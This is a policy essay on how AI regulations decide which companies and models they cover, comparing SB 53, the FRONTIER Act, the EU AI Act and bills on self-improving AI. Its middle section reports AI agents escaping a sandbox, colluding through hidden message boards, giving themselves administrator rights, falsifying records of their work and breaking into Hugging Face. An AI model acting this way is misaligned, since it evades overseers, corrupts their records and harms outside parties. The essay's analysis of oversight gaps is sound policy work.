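Spending is a good way to identify the companies at the frontier, of which Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the US, but it can miss dangerous models. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 13,500 hours of H100 time, or $27,000 at $2 an hour. If the original model were freely available, a small group could spend that much to weaken its safeguards or train it on specialist material about hacking. A spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would not cover this group.

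Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they don't claim to have a good answer for what else to do. They doubt that restrictions on owning and using powerful models would work for long without close international coordination, and they worry about the harm to personal liberty. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also argue that the leading firms would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose some risks that weaker ones do not. That seems right, but it means entity-based rules would be only one layer of regulation, and some other law would have to cover the small group.

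The opposite error is to cover a company that spends heavily on AI but does nothing risky, such as a film service with an expensive recommendation system. To avoid this, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counts only spending on certain research. It covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on that research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The research must involve training advanced models on extensive and diverse data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The models must also be meant to show adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

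This brings back the questions of generality and human-level status, which the company trigger was supposed to avoid. But the sample statute applies based on what the company is trying to build, which is much easier to establish than whether it has succeeded. A firm that tells investors it is building AGI would struggle to deny that aim to a regulator. The spending test then excludes most firms with that aim, since few have $1 billion a year to spend on it.

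A company might also split its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for example through banking law's tests of common control. They also expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms.

### Revenue and spending in real bills

The existing laws and bills combine these tests in different ways.

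| Rule | Money test | Period | Is there also a compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year | Yes, 10^26 |
| Michigan's HB 4668 | Spending of at least $100 million, including $5 million on one model | Past year | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion on research into general AI | Previous calendar year, or planned for this one | No |
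| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Past 36 months | Yes, 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Past 36 months | Yes, 10^26 |

California's SB 53 also uses revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. Suppose a laboratory raised $3 billion from investors, spent it all on training enormous models and sold nothing. SB 53 would require it to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but not to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The same would be true of a company that trained such models in the hope of reaching superintelligence before it sold a product.

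Michigan's bill would cover that laboratory because its thresholds are based on spending, not compute. It would also cover a developer that trains many efficient models. Under the earlier cost assumptions, ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would together cost about $112 million. None would come near California's compute threshold, but the developer would pass both of Michigan's spending thresholds. The $5 million minimum for a single model pays for only about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it mainly excludes companies that spread their spending over many small projects.

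The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, puts more weight on spending than California does. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

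To fall into either of the two higher tiers, a company and its affiliates must meet both the revenue and the spending tests, which are recalculated on the first day of every month. Spending a billion dollars over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Spending on any kind of AI counts, including security and evaluation as well as training. It counts regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts or tax return, so the company can't stay below the threshold simply by classifying it differently.

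According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a risk framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier. The $3 billion laboratory would still fall outside the middle tier if it had no revenue, even though its spending was three times the threshold.

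The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or shares a controlling owner through one. Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue might not count. A court could read the definition more broadly, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

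The other weakness is that a new official in the Department of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But if the evidence showed that 10^26 was too high, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, the official could not reduce it.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The thresholds in the table come from the July bill. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined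 the revised bill.

Thresholds based on money do well on the three workability tests. A company knows its budget before the year begins, and auditors already check its revenue. AI spending is somewhat harder to measure, because the same chips may train a new model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so the company has to divide their cost between the two uses. A company near the threshold could choose a method of dividing costs that moves its total up or down. But accountants can document the method for others to check, and the leading developers are unlikely to be near the threshold.

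### When does AI research become self-improvement?

An activity trigger applies when a company does a particular thing, regardless of its revenue or the model it uses. Lawmakers have become most interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, because it could make progress faster than people can check it. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than expected, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

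California's November 2026 report recommends giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". The report also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

These two recommendations need very different triggers. Only a handful of companies could plausibly build a system that designs its own successor, but "all AI companies" might include a hospital that trains a program to read X-rays. Legislators could keep the baseline requirements light enough for the hospital or define "AI company" more narrowly. To cover only developers of broad models, they would need a test of generality.

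The phrase "without human input" is a problem for the cap because human involvement varies by degree. Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in the software that trains the next model. AI has helped build its successor, but this is ordinary engineering. At the other extreme, a system chooses the research question, designs a model, trains it and puts it to work on the next version. Many cases fall in between, such as an agent that runs a hundred experiments overnight and leaves a person to pick the best.

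The Governor's description, read strictly, covers only the extreme case, and a company could avoid the cap by having someone approve each design. California's rules on automated hiring leave a similar gap when human review is only nominal. A broader definition, such as any use of AI in AI research, would cover the bug fix and probably every software company that trains a model.

### What the new bills would measure

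On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Bonta is sponsoring. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, Focal News reported.

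The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. A later article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a more conditional power. If AI were found to be advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the office could restrict automated research, delay the internal use of new models or require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risk.

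The draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a frontier model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

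| Proposal | Who would be covered | What officials would measure |
|---|---|---|
| California's November recommendations | All AI companies, for the baseline standards | For the cap, whether AI designs its successor without people |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | The five labs moving fastest | Share of computing power used for self-improvement, and the delay before a new model helps to train others |
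| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Compute, revenue and AI spending, with no measure of self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Developers of frontier models | Growth in capabilities, inputs to development and human oversight |

Other proposals are stricter or more lenient. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI, and the wider package includes plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a federal ban that would carry criminal penalties and last until safeguards existed. A vague definition would do the most harm in a law like Khanna's, because an engineer would need to know which uses of a coding assistant were crimes. The Self-Improving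 AI Monitoring Act would start by having CAISI track how AI systems autonomously develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

### Counting the computing power

Becker's cap looks like the most measurable of these, since companies already record how they use their chips. It is harder to decide which computing power counts as self-improvement. If a company's agents write a trillion tokens while designing and testing code for a new model, and each token takes 4 × 10^11 operations, their work takes 4 × 10^23 operations. That is 0.4 percent of the computing power needed to train the new model, if training takes 10^26 operations. A cap that counted just the agents' work might never restrict anyone, but a cap that also counted the training run they designed could cover nearly everything a laboratory does.

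A percentage cap also allows more self-improvement as a company's total computing power grows. A company with 100,000 chips and a 20 percent cap could use 20,000 for self-improvement. If it bought another 100,000, it could use 40,000. If the total included chips used to answer customers' questions, a company with a popular chatbot would be allowed more automated research than a rival with no customers. The quarterly reviews could correct for this, but a limit on the absolute amount of computing power used for self-improvement would avoid the problem.

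The waiting period is easier to apply. The company can record when it finished a model and when that model first worked on another, and an evaluator can check those dates against the company's computer logs. The rule would still need to define "finished", because developers save and test many versions during training. It could also cover practices that involve no autonomous research, such as using a new model's answers to train a smaller one, even if people made every decision.

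Choosing the five fastest labs would be harder still. A company that rises from 100 to 130 points on a capability index has moved faster than a leader that rises from 150 to 160, but the leader probably has the more dangerous model. A lab also can't know in advance whether it will be in the top five, because that depends on its rivals. If the state updated the list often, a cap that worked could slow a company enough to remove it from the list, and the company could then speed up again. Naming the companies for a fixed period, or covering every developer above a spending threshold, would give companies much better notice of whether the rules apply to them.

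Outside verifiers would need access to a company's internal records. Without them, they can see that a new model is better but not whether an engineer or an agent thought of the improvement. If the two worked on it together, the company itself may find it hard to say. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own staff and logs, has struggled to apply its threshold for AI-driven research.

The monthly reports are therefore probably the most useful part of Becker's bill to start with. Evaluators could spend a few months learning which records distinguish an agent's research from an engineer's before the state chose a percentage. The state would need the reported figures anyway to know whether a 20 percent cap was strict or meaningless. But that delay could matter a great deal if self-improvement is as close as Anthropic thinks.

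## What happens when a model has an ability nobody predicted?

Lawmakers have to choose what will trigger a rule before they know what later models will be able to do. A model can then surprise them in three ways. A danger they already knew about can arrive earlier than they expected. A danger nobody predicted can appear. Or a danger can appear before the company releases the model, when most rules about products don't yet apply. The best-documented case from 2026 had elements of all three.

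### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. OpenAI, Google and the EU's Code of Practice had already listed hacking as a danger.

Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws was surprising because it arrived early. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI estimated that this ability was about seven months ahead of the old trend, on which a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

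Most triggers still work when an ability appears earlier than expected, because they do not depend on predicting when it will appear. If Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, California's SB 53 covered it from the start of training. A capability threshold for hacking would have applied as soon as testers saw the results.

The weak point was the duties imposed by California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Anthropic's had no threshold for hacking. A less careful company with the same model, whose framework also had no hacking threshold, could probably have sold the model to everyone in April without breaking the law.

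### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early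 accounts had assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

Even specialists had not expected this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) admits she began the investigation with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but she found large teams whose members sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

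The hacking was a known danger, but the cooperation is the closest thing in 2026 to a danger that nobody had listed. The EU Code's category of "loss of control" is broad enough to include it, but a developer that checks for loss of control by testing one copy of a model at a time would never see a thousand copies organise themselves. Because it all happened inside a test, the danger appeared before one of the models involved was on sale.

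There had been earlier signs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to get out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and found a way to the wider internet. At OpenAI, agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. On 4 July a change the agents made caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights on an internal system. OpenAI revoked the rights, patched the system and continued training, but four days later the agents had a new message board.

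### Why the break-in was not reportable

SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said the break-in fell outside regulation because of the compute threshold, but the law's definition of an incident was a bigger obstacle to covering it.

A report is due only if a frontier model was involved and the event was a critical safety incident. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exceeded the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. State officials have said that the break-in was not the kind of event that must be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told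 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". By that reasoning, the break-in would have gone unreported even if the compute threshold had been 10^25 FLOP.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known losses were small. That leaves the fourth category, which has three parts:

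1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is arguable. The agents evaded restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
2. This happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It probably did, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and not to see whether agents would deceive the company.
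3. The incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest part to meet, because a break-in with little damage is a long way from 50 deaths.

KQED reads the second part more strictly, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, since the exclusion depends on what the tester was trying to provoke. The evidence on deception also got stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own work. But an event has to satisfy all three parts, so this one could still have failed the third.

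Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition in September 2025, when they amended the bill so that several categories covered only incidents that resulted in harm. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, so their laws would probably have given the same result.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a definition of catastrophic risk that covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". A company could also argue, then, that an ability nobody predicted was not foreseeable. Courts often ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so the argument might fail for a break-in by a model that its developer was training to hack. It would be stronger for a kind of harm that no one had discussed.

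Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition is circular. Officials need information about an incident to judge whether it shows increased risk, but the company has to send that information only if the incident shows increased risk.

### Which trigger would have applied, and when?

| Trigger | Mythos Preview | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Generality, as in the EU | Yes, once on the EU market | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, disputed for the unreleased model |
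| Training compute above 10^26 | Probably, from the start of training | Unknown |
| Dangerous capability | After the hacking tests | Too late, because the tests were where the harm happened |
| Use, such as hiring or lending | No | No |
| Company size or spending | Before training began | Before training began |
| Activity, such as testing for hacking with the filters off | When the tests began | When the tests began |

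In the Hugging Face case, the test itself exposed an outsider to the danger. A capability trigger that depended on the test's result could not have required better isolation during the test, which is a worse problem than late notice.

An activity trigger would have fitted better. Laboratories must contain dangerous microbes according to the work they do with them, whether or not a sample has infected anybody. A similar AI rule could require developers to isolate any test in which they remove a model's usual safeguards and ask it to attack software. Regulators could have written such a rule without foreseeing the cooperation, because they would only have needed to foresee that a hacking test might go wrong.

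OpenAI itself has asked for something similar. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. But OpenAI would define those incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the outage of 4 July, by which time the agents had taken over only OpenAI's own systems. The outage came a week before the attack, so it was the better warning.

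### Would an earlier report have helped?

Reporting deadlines vary widely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act sets 72 hours, while California and the EU's Code of Practice vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If these rules had been in force and had covered the outage of 4 July, a report due within 72 hours or five days of the outage would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

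| Rule | Deadline for reporting the outage | Before the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 7 July | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days | 9 July | Yes |
| California, 15 days | 19 July | No |

A report on 7 July might still have changed nothing. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and at that point OpenAI would honestly have written that it had found and fixed the problem. An official would have needed the power, the staff and some reason to ask whether the agents could do it again.

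Investigators have the same difficulty after the event. Wijk and colleagues got access because OpenAI invited them, and they describe the company as forthcoming. But OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May, and they agreed not to assess the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. An agency with legal powers to investigate could have asked about those too. California's Attorney General did open an investigation, but in response to a public scandal, not a report under SB 53.

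Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Readers may learn very little from the first report if the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not count as a critical safety incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

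Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. He may well be right about the break-in, but he has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim now.

### How fast can officials catch up?

Officials need to act before the same ability spreads to models that anyone can download. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models, whose parameters are public, trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If Mythos Preview followed that pattern, people could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026. The pattern may not hold for a model that was ahead of the trend, but it gives a rough idea of how much time regulators have.

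Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a single general-purpose model as having systemic risk without changing any law. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, training data, types of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach in the EU. Reach counts as high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model.

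Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel needs only to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This works fairly well for unexpected dangers, because they do not have to be on a list. But the experts have to learn of a danger first, and they are least likely to notice one that appears in a company's internal tests.

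Designation would have added little for the 2026 surprises, because the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP already. Designation is more useful for models below a threshold. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of DeepSeek's latest models, which were too small for California's threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Being easy to hijack is a weakness, not an advanced ability, so the Commission might have to rely on such a model's reach to designate it, and California could not designate it.

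Changing the EU's threshold takes longer. The Commission can do it by a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts under powers legislators have given it. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The change could therefore take most of the four to seven months even after the Commission has finished drafting it.

California is slower still, because only legislators can act on its yearly review. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, nearly a year and a half after the break-in. An urgency measure could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

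| Means of catching up | How fast it can work | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU designation of a model | No fixed minimum | No publicly known case |
| Alert from the EU's scientific panel | No fixed minimum | No publicly known case |
| EU delegated act on thresholds | Three to six months after adoption | No publicly known case |
| California's review of definitions | Yearly, followed by legislation | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
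| SB 53 incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force, but did not cover the break-in |
| California's emergency shutdown order | Immediately | Only a recommendation |

There is a case for changing general rules slowly. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave people exposed. Thresholds are also useful because they give advance notice, which would be lost if they changed after every incident. But neither point is a reason for officials to wait a year before asking questions about one model.

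### Shutting a model down

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report behind California's November recommendations, would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The Governor of California announced that companies would also need containment plans for shutting down their models, and that someone else would have to check those plans. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully stop a system.

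Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that refuses. But taking a model off the market does not stop the company from running it internally, and the trouble in July involved internal use.

A shutdown order would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. The attack began on 11 July and had mostly wound down by the next day. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Even an official with unlimited powers would not have known which company to contact until OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July.

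The power to order a shutdown makes more sense for an emergency that lasts. A company might know that its agents were still active on other people's computers but hesitate to stop them because the same model served millions of paying customers. An order would require the company to shut the model down, and a rule that developers must keep a working off switch would help ensure that the company was able to comply.

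It would do little about open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Wiener, who supports much stricter rules, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" for the many models already available to download.

Legislators would also have to decide what kind of emergency triggers the law. A list of dangers would leave out new kinds, while a phrase like "serious danger to the public" could let a governor shut down a company's main product on weak evidence. A broad standard with a short time limit and quick court review seems better, because the law is meant for events its drafters could not describe. Without such a law, officials tend to improvise. The Center for AI Safety points out that the US government has already used a supply-chain designation and export controls to try to restrict access to frontier models.

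### Covered, but for what?

Broad triggers, such as generality, compute or company size, seem better suited to unknown dangers because they apply to a model before anyone knows what it can do.

The Hugging Face case shows that a broad trigger can achieve little when the list of reportable incidents is narrow. OpenAI evidently considers itself covered by laws like SB 53, since it publishes a framework to meet its obligations under them, but the law did not require it to report the break-in. The voluntary federal review has a similar gap. It gives the government up to 30 days to test a model before release, but the tests are for hacking, so an unexpected ability in another area could go unnoticed.

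Covering a company under AI rules is still useful because it gives officials someone to question. The EU's AI Office could ask OpenAI for more documents after the break-in because the company already had duties under the AI Act. A regulator that enforced only rules on hiring and lending would have had no reason to contact the company.

The best answer is probably to combine a broad trigger with some duties that do not depend on a list. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report whatever is most likely to change the understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. The 4 July outage would have qualified on at least two of those grounds.

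One drawback of requiring companies to report unexpected behavior is the number of reports. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiment. If it launched 20,000 and one in a hundred did something unexpected, a duty to report each case separately would have produced 200 reports from that experiment alone. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine minor events in periodic reports and, for serious events, send a brief notice first and the details later. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason not to look hard.

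Somebody still has to notice an ability that nobody predicted. OpenAI learned about its agents' cooperation from an outage, not from a test score. A duty to monitor what agents do during training and testing would therefore probably catch more surprises than a longer list of tests. The monitoring would need records that the agents cannot change, since Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all minor, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined.

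## What would be lost if laws dropped the word "general"?

California's SB 53 contains a test of generality, although people usually describe it as a compute law. It covers only "frontier models", and a model must be a "foundation model" to qualify, however much compute went into training it. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) sets three conditions for a foundation model: its training data must be broad, its developer must have designed it for "generality of output", and it must be adaptable to many different tasks.

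New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* use the same three conditions word for word. The first version of the RAISE Act did not include them. According to FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, it applied to "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations and used a cost floor to narrow the group further. New York added the breadth conditions when it copied California's definitions.

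Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a model must *display* generality, so the test is what the finished model does. Under California's SB 53, it is what the developer designed the model for. The difference could matter if a company built a model for one job and it turned out to handle fifty, since the model might be general under the EU law but not under California's. The advantage of California's wording is that a developer knows what it intends before training starts.

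### Why the clause causes little dispute

Nobody seems to have argued in public that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is too narrow to fall under SB 53, mainly because a training run of that size costs about $112 million on the assumptions used earlier, and companies that spend that much build models to sell for as many purposes as possible. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above the threshold at only a handful. The European Commission's hypothetical narrow models use 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

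The EU's category starts at around 10^23 operations, which cost about $112,000, and many specialised models could be that large. The EU's vague wording has drawn complaints. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies have to assess their models closely. California's wording is no more precise, but it causes less trouble because so few models are near the threshold.

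That could change if legislators lowered the threshold. Until it was amended in September 2025, SB 53 included some foundation models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The yearly review of the law's definitions may not help with a dispute about breadth, because the Department of Technology does not have to review the term "foundation model".

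### Five systems, with and without the word

To see what the generality wording does, suppose EU legislators deleted the references to generality and to a wide range of tasks in Article 3(63), and the word "general-purpose" from the rest of the rules on models. The rules would then cover any AI model that companies can build into a variety of products, except models still in research or development. The 10^23 criterion would also disappear, because it is only evidence of generality. Suppose California also deleted its definition of a foundation model, so that SB 53 covered any AI model above 10^26.

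The table applies both versions to five invented systems. The large language model's developer has more than $500 million in revenue, and all five systems are on sale in the EU.

| System | EU rules now | EU rules without the generality wording | SB 53, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose, presumed to have systemic risk | No change | Not covered |
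| Distilled model skilled at finding software flaws, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose, unless finding flaws is nearly all it does well | Covered either way | Not covered |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Protein-design model, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| CV-screening tool built on the language model | High-risk because of its use | No change | Not covered |

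Nothing changes in California, because all five systems are below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would bring the large language model under the law, so the threshold currently matters far more than the wording about breadth.

In the EU, the large language model keeps its status because its training took more than 10^25 operations and it can clearly do a broad range of tasks. The CV tool is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, under a rule that does not refer to generality. The tool's maker would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the language model's original training compute to modify that model. That is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than anyone needs to rank CVs.

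The flaw-finding model writes text and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, so it meets the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. Its developer could still claim the exception for narrow models, but that exception would disappear if the law had no generality test.

Dropping the word "general" would affect the weather and protein models most. Both exceed 10^23, but neither produces any of the listed outputs, so the Commission's criterion suggests excluding them. A protein-design model does write strings of letters, but each letter stands for a building block, and the strings can't be used to hold a conversation. Without the generality wording, the developers of these models would have the same basic duties as the developer of a chatbot. Releasing the models free under an open licence would remove only some of those duties. The European Commission's *General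 FAQ* explains that open-source developers can be exempt from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

The weather model might even face the heavier duties for systemic risk. Those depend on whether a model matches the abilities recorded in what the European Commission's *Article 3* calls "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Without "general-purpose", the most advanced models would include the best weather model, which would therefore meet the threshold. Its developer might then have to assess the model's risks to society. The word therefore also determines which models officials compare. It does the same in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines frontier AI by performance relative to the state of the art. Without "general-purpose", that definition would also cover the best chess program, which would then need an auditor.

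### Keeping harmless narrow models out

In the EU, this is the clearest effect of the generality wording, as the weather model shows. Legislators could achieve much of the same effect with a list. They could turn the Commission's criterion into a fixed rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^23 operations that generates language, or images or video from text, and no others. The rule would still exclude the weather and protein models.

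But the rule would also cover harmless models, such as the European Commission's transcription and music examples, and each kind would need its own exclusion. When someone built a large model that only translates or only reads handwriting, officials would have to add another exclusion.

A list of output types can also leave out models that should be covered. Suppose a company trains a robot-control model that can cook, repair bicycles and change a patient's bandages. A fixed rule would not cover it, because it generates movements, which are not on the list. Under the present test, its developer could not rely on output type alone to avoid the law, because the model would be general in any ordinary sense.

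The list would be easier to apply than the current test, and most of its mistakes would be minor, such as making a translation company write some documents it might otherwise have skipped. An agency that could amend the list quickly could probably do without a general standard. The standard seems worth keeping if only legislators could amend the list.

In California, the price of a 10^26 training run already keeps narrow models out of the law's scope, but a large company could well spend $11 million on a 10^25 model that does only one task. If California lowers its threshold, the foundation-model definition will start to exclude real models, and developers will have a reason to argue about whether their models meet it.

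### Products with no set purpose

The maker of the CV tool has to show that the tool is accurate enough for hiring. To do that, the maker needs information about the underlying language model, which another company trained. Under the AI Act, the model's developer must supply this information without being asked. It includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, what a customer needs to integrate it, and where the training data came from.

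A list of uses cannot replace this duty, because a language model's developer can say that it intends none of them. Schwab and colleagues add that every system built on a model inherits abilities that the model gained in training and that "are not visible from any single application". For example, whether a model can make sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the companies that build on it did not choose.

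A study of 20 jurisdictions gives some idea of what happens without separate rules for models. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. This can't be blamed on definitions alone, because these governments have no frontier developer at home, and a country whose AI models all come from abroad may find it easier to regulate the banks and employers that use them.

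Instead of relying on generality, a rule could apply to anyone who supplies a model to other businesses as a component, whatever the model does. The AI Act already has a similar rule in Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information the maker needs. Nobody has tested it at scale, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. A firm with 30 staff is also badly placed to negotiate with OpenAI, so a fixed duty to supply standard information would suit small firms better.

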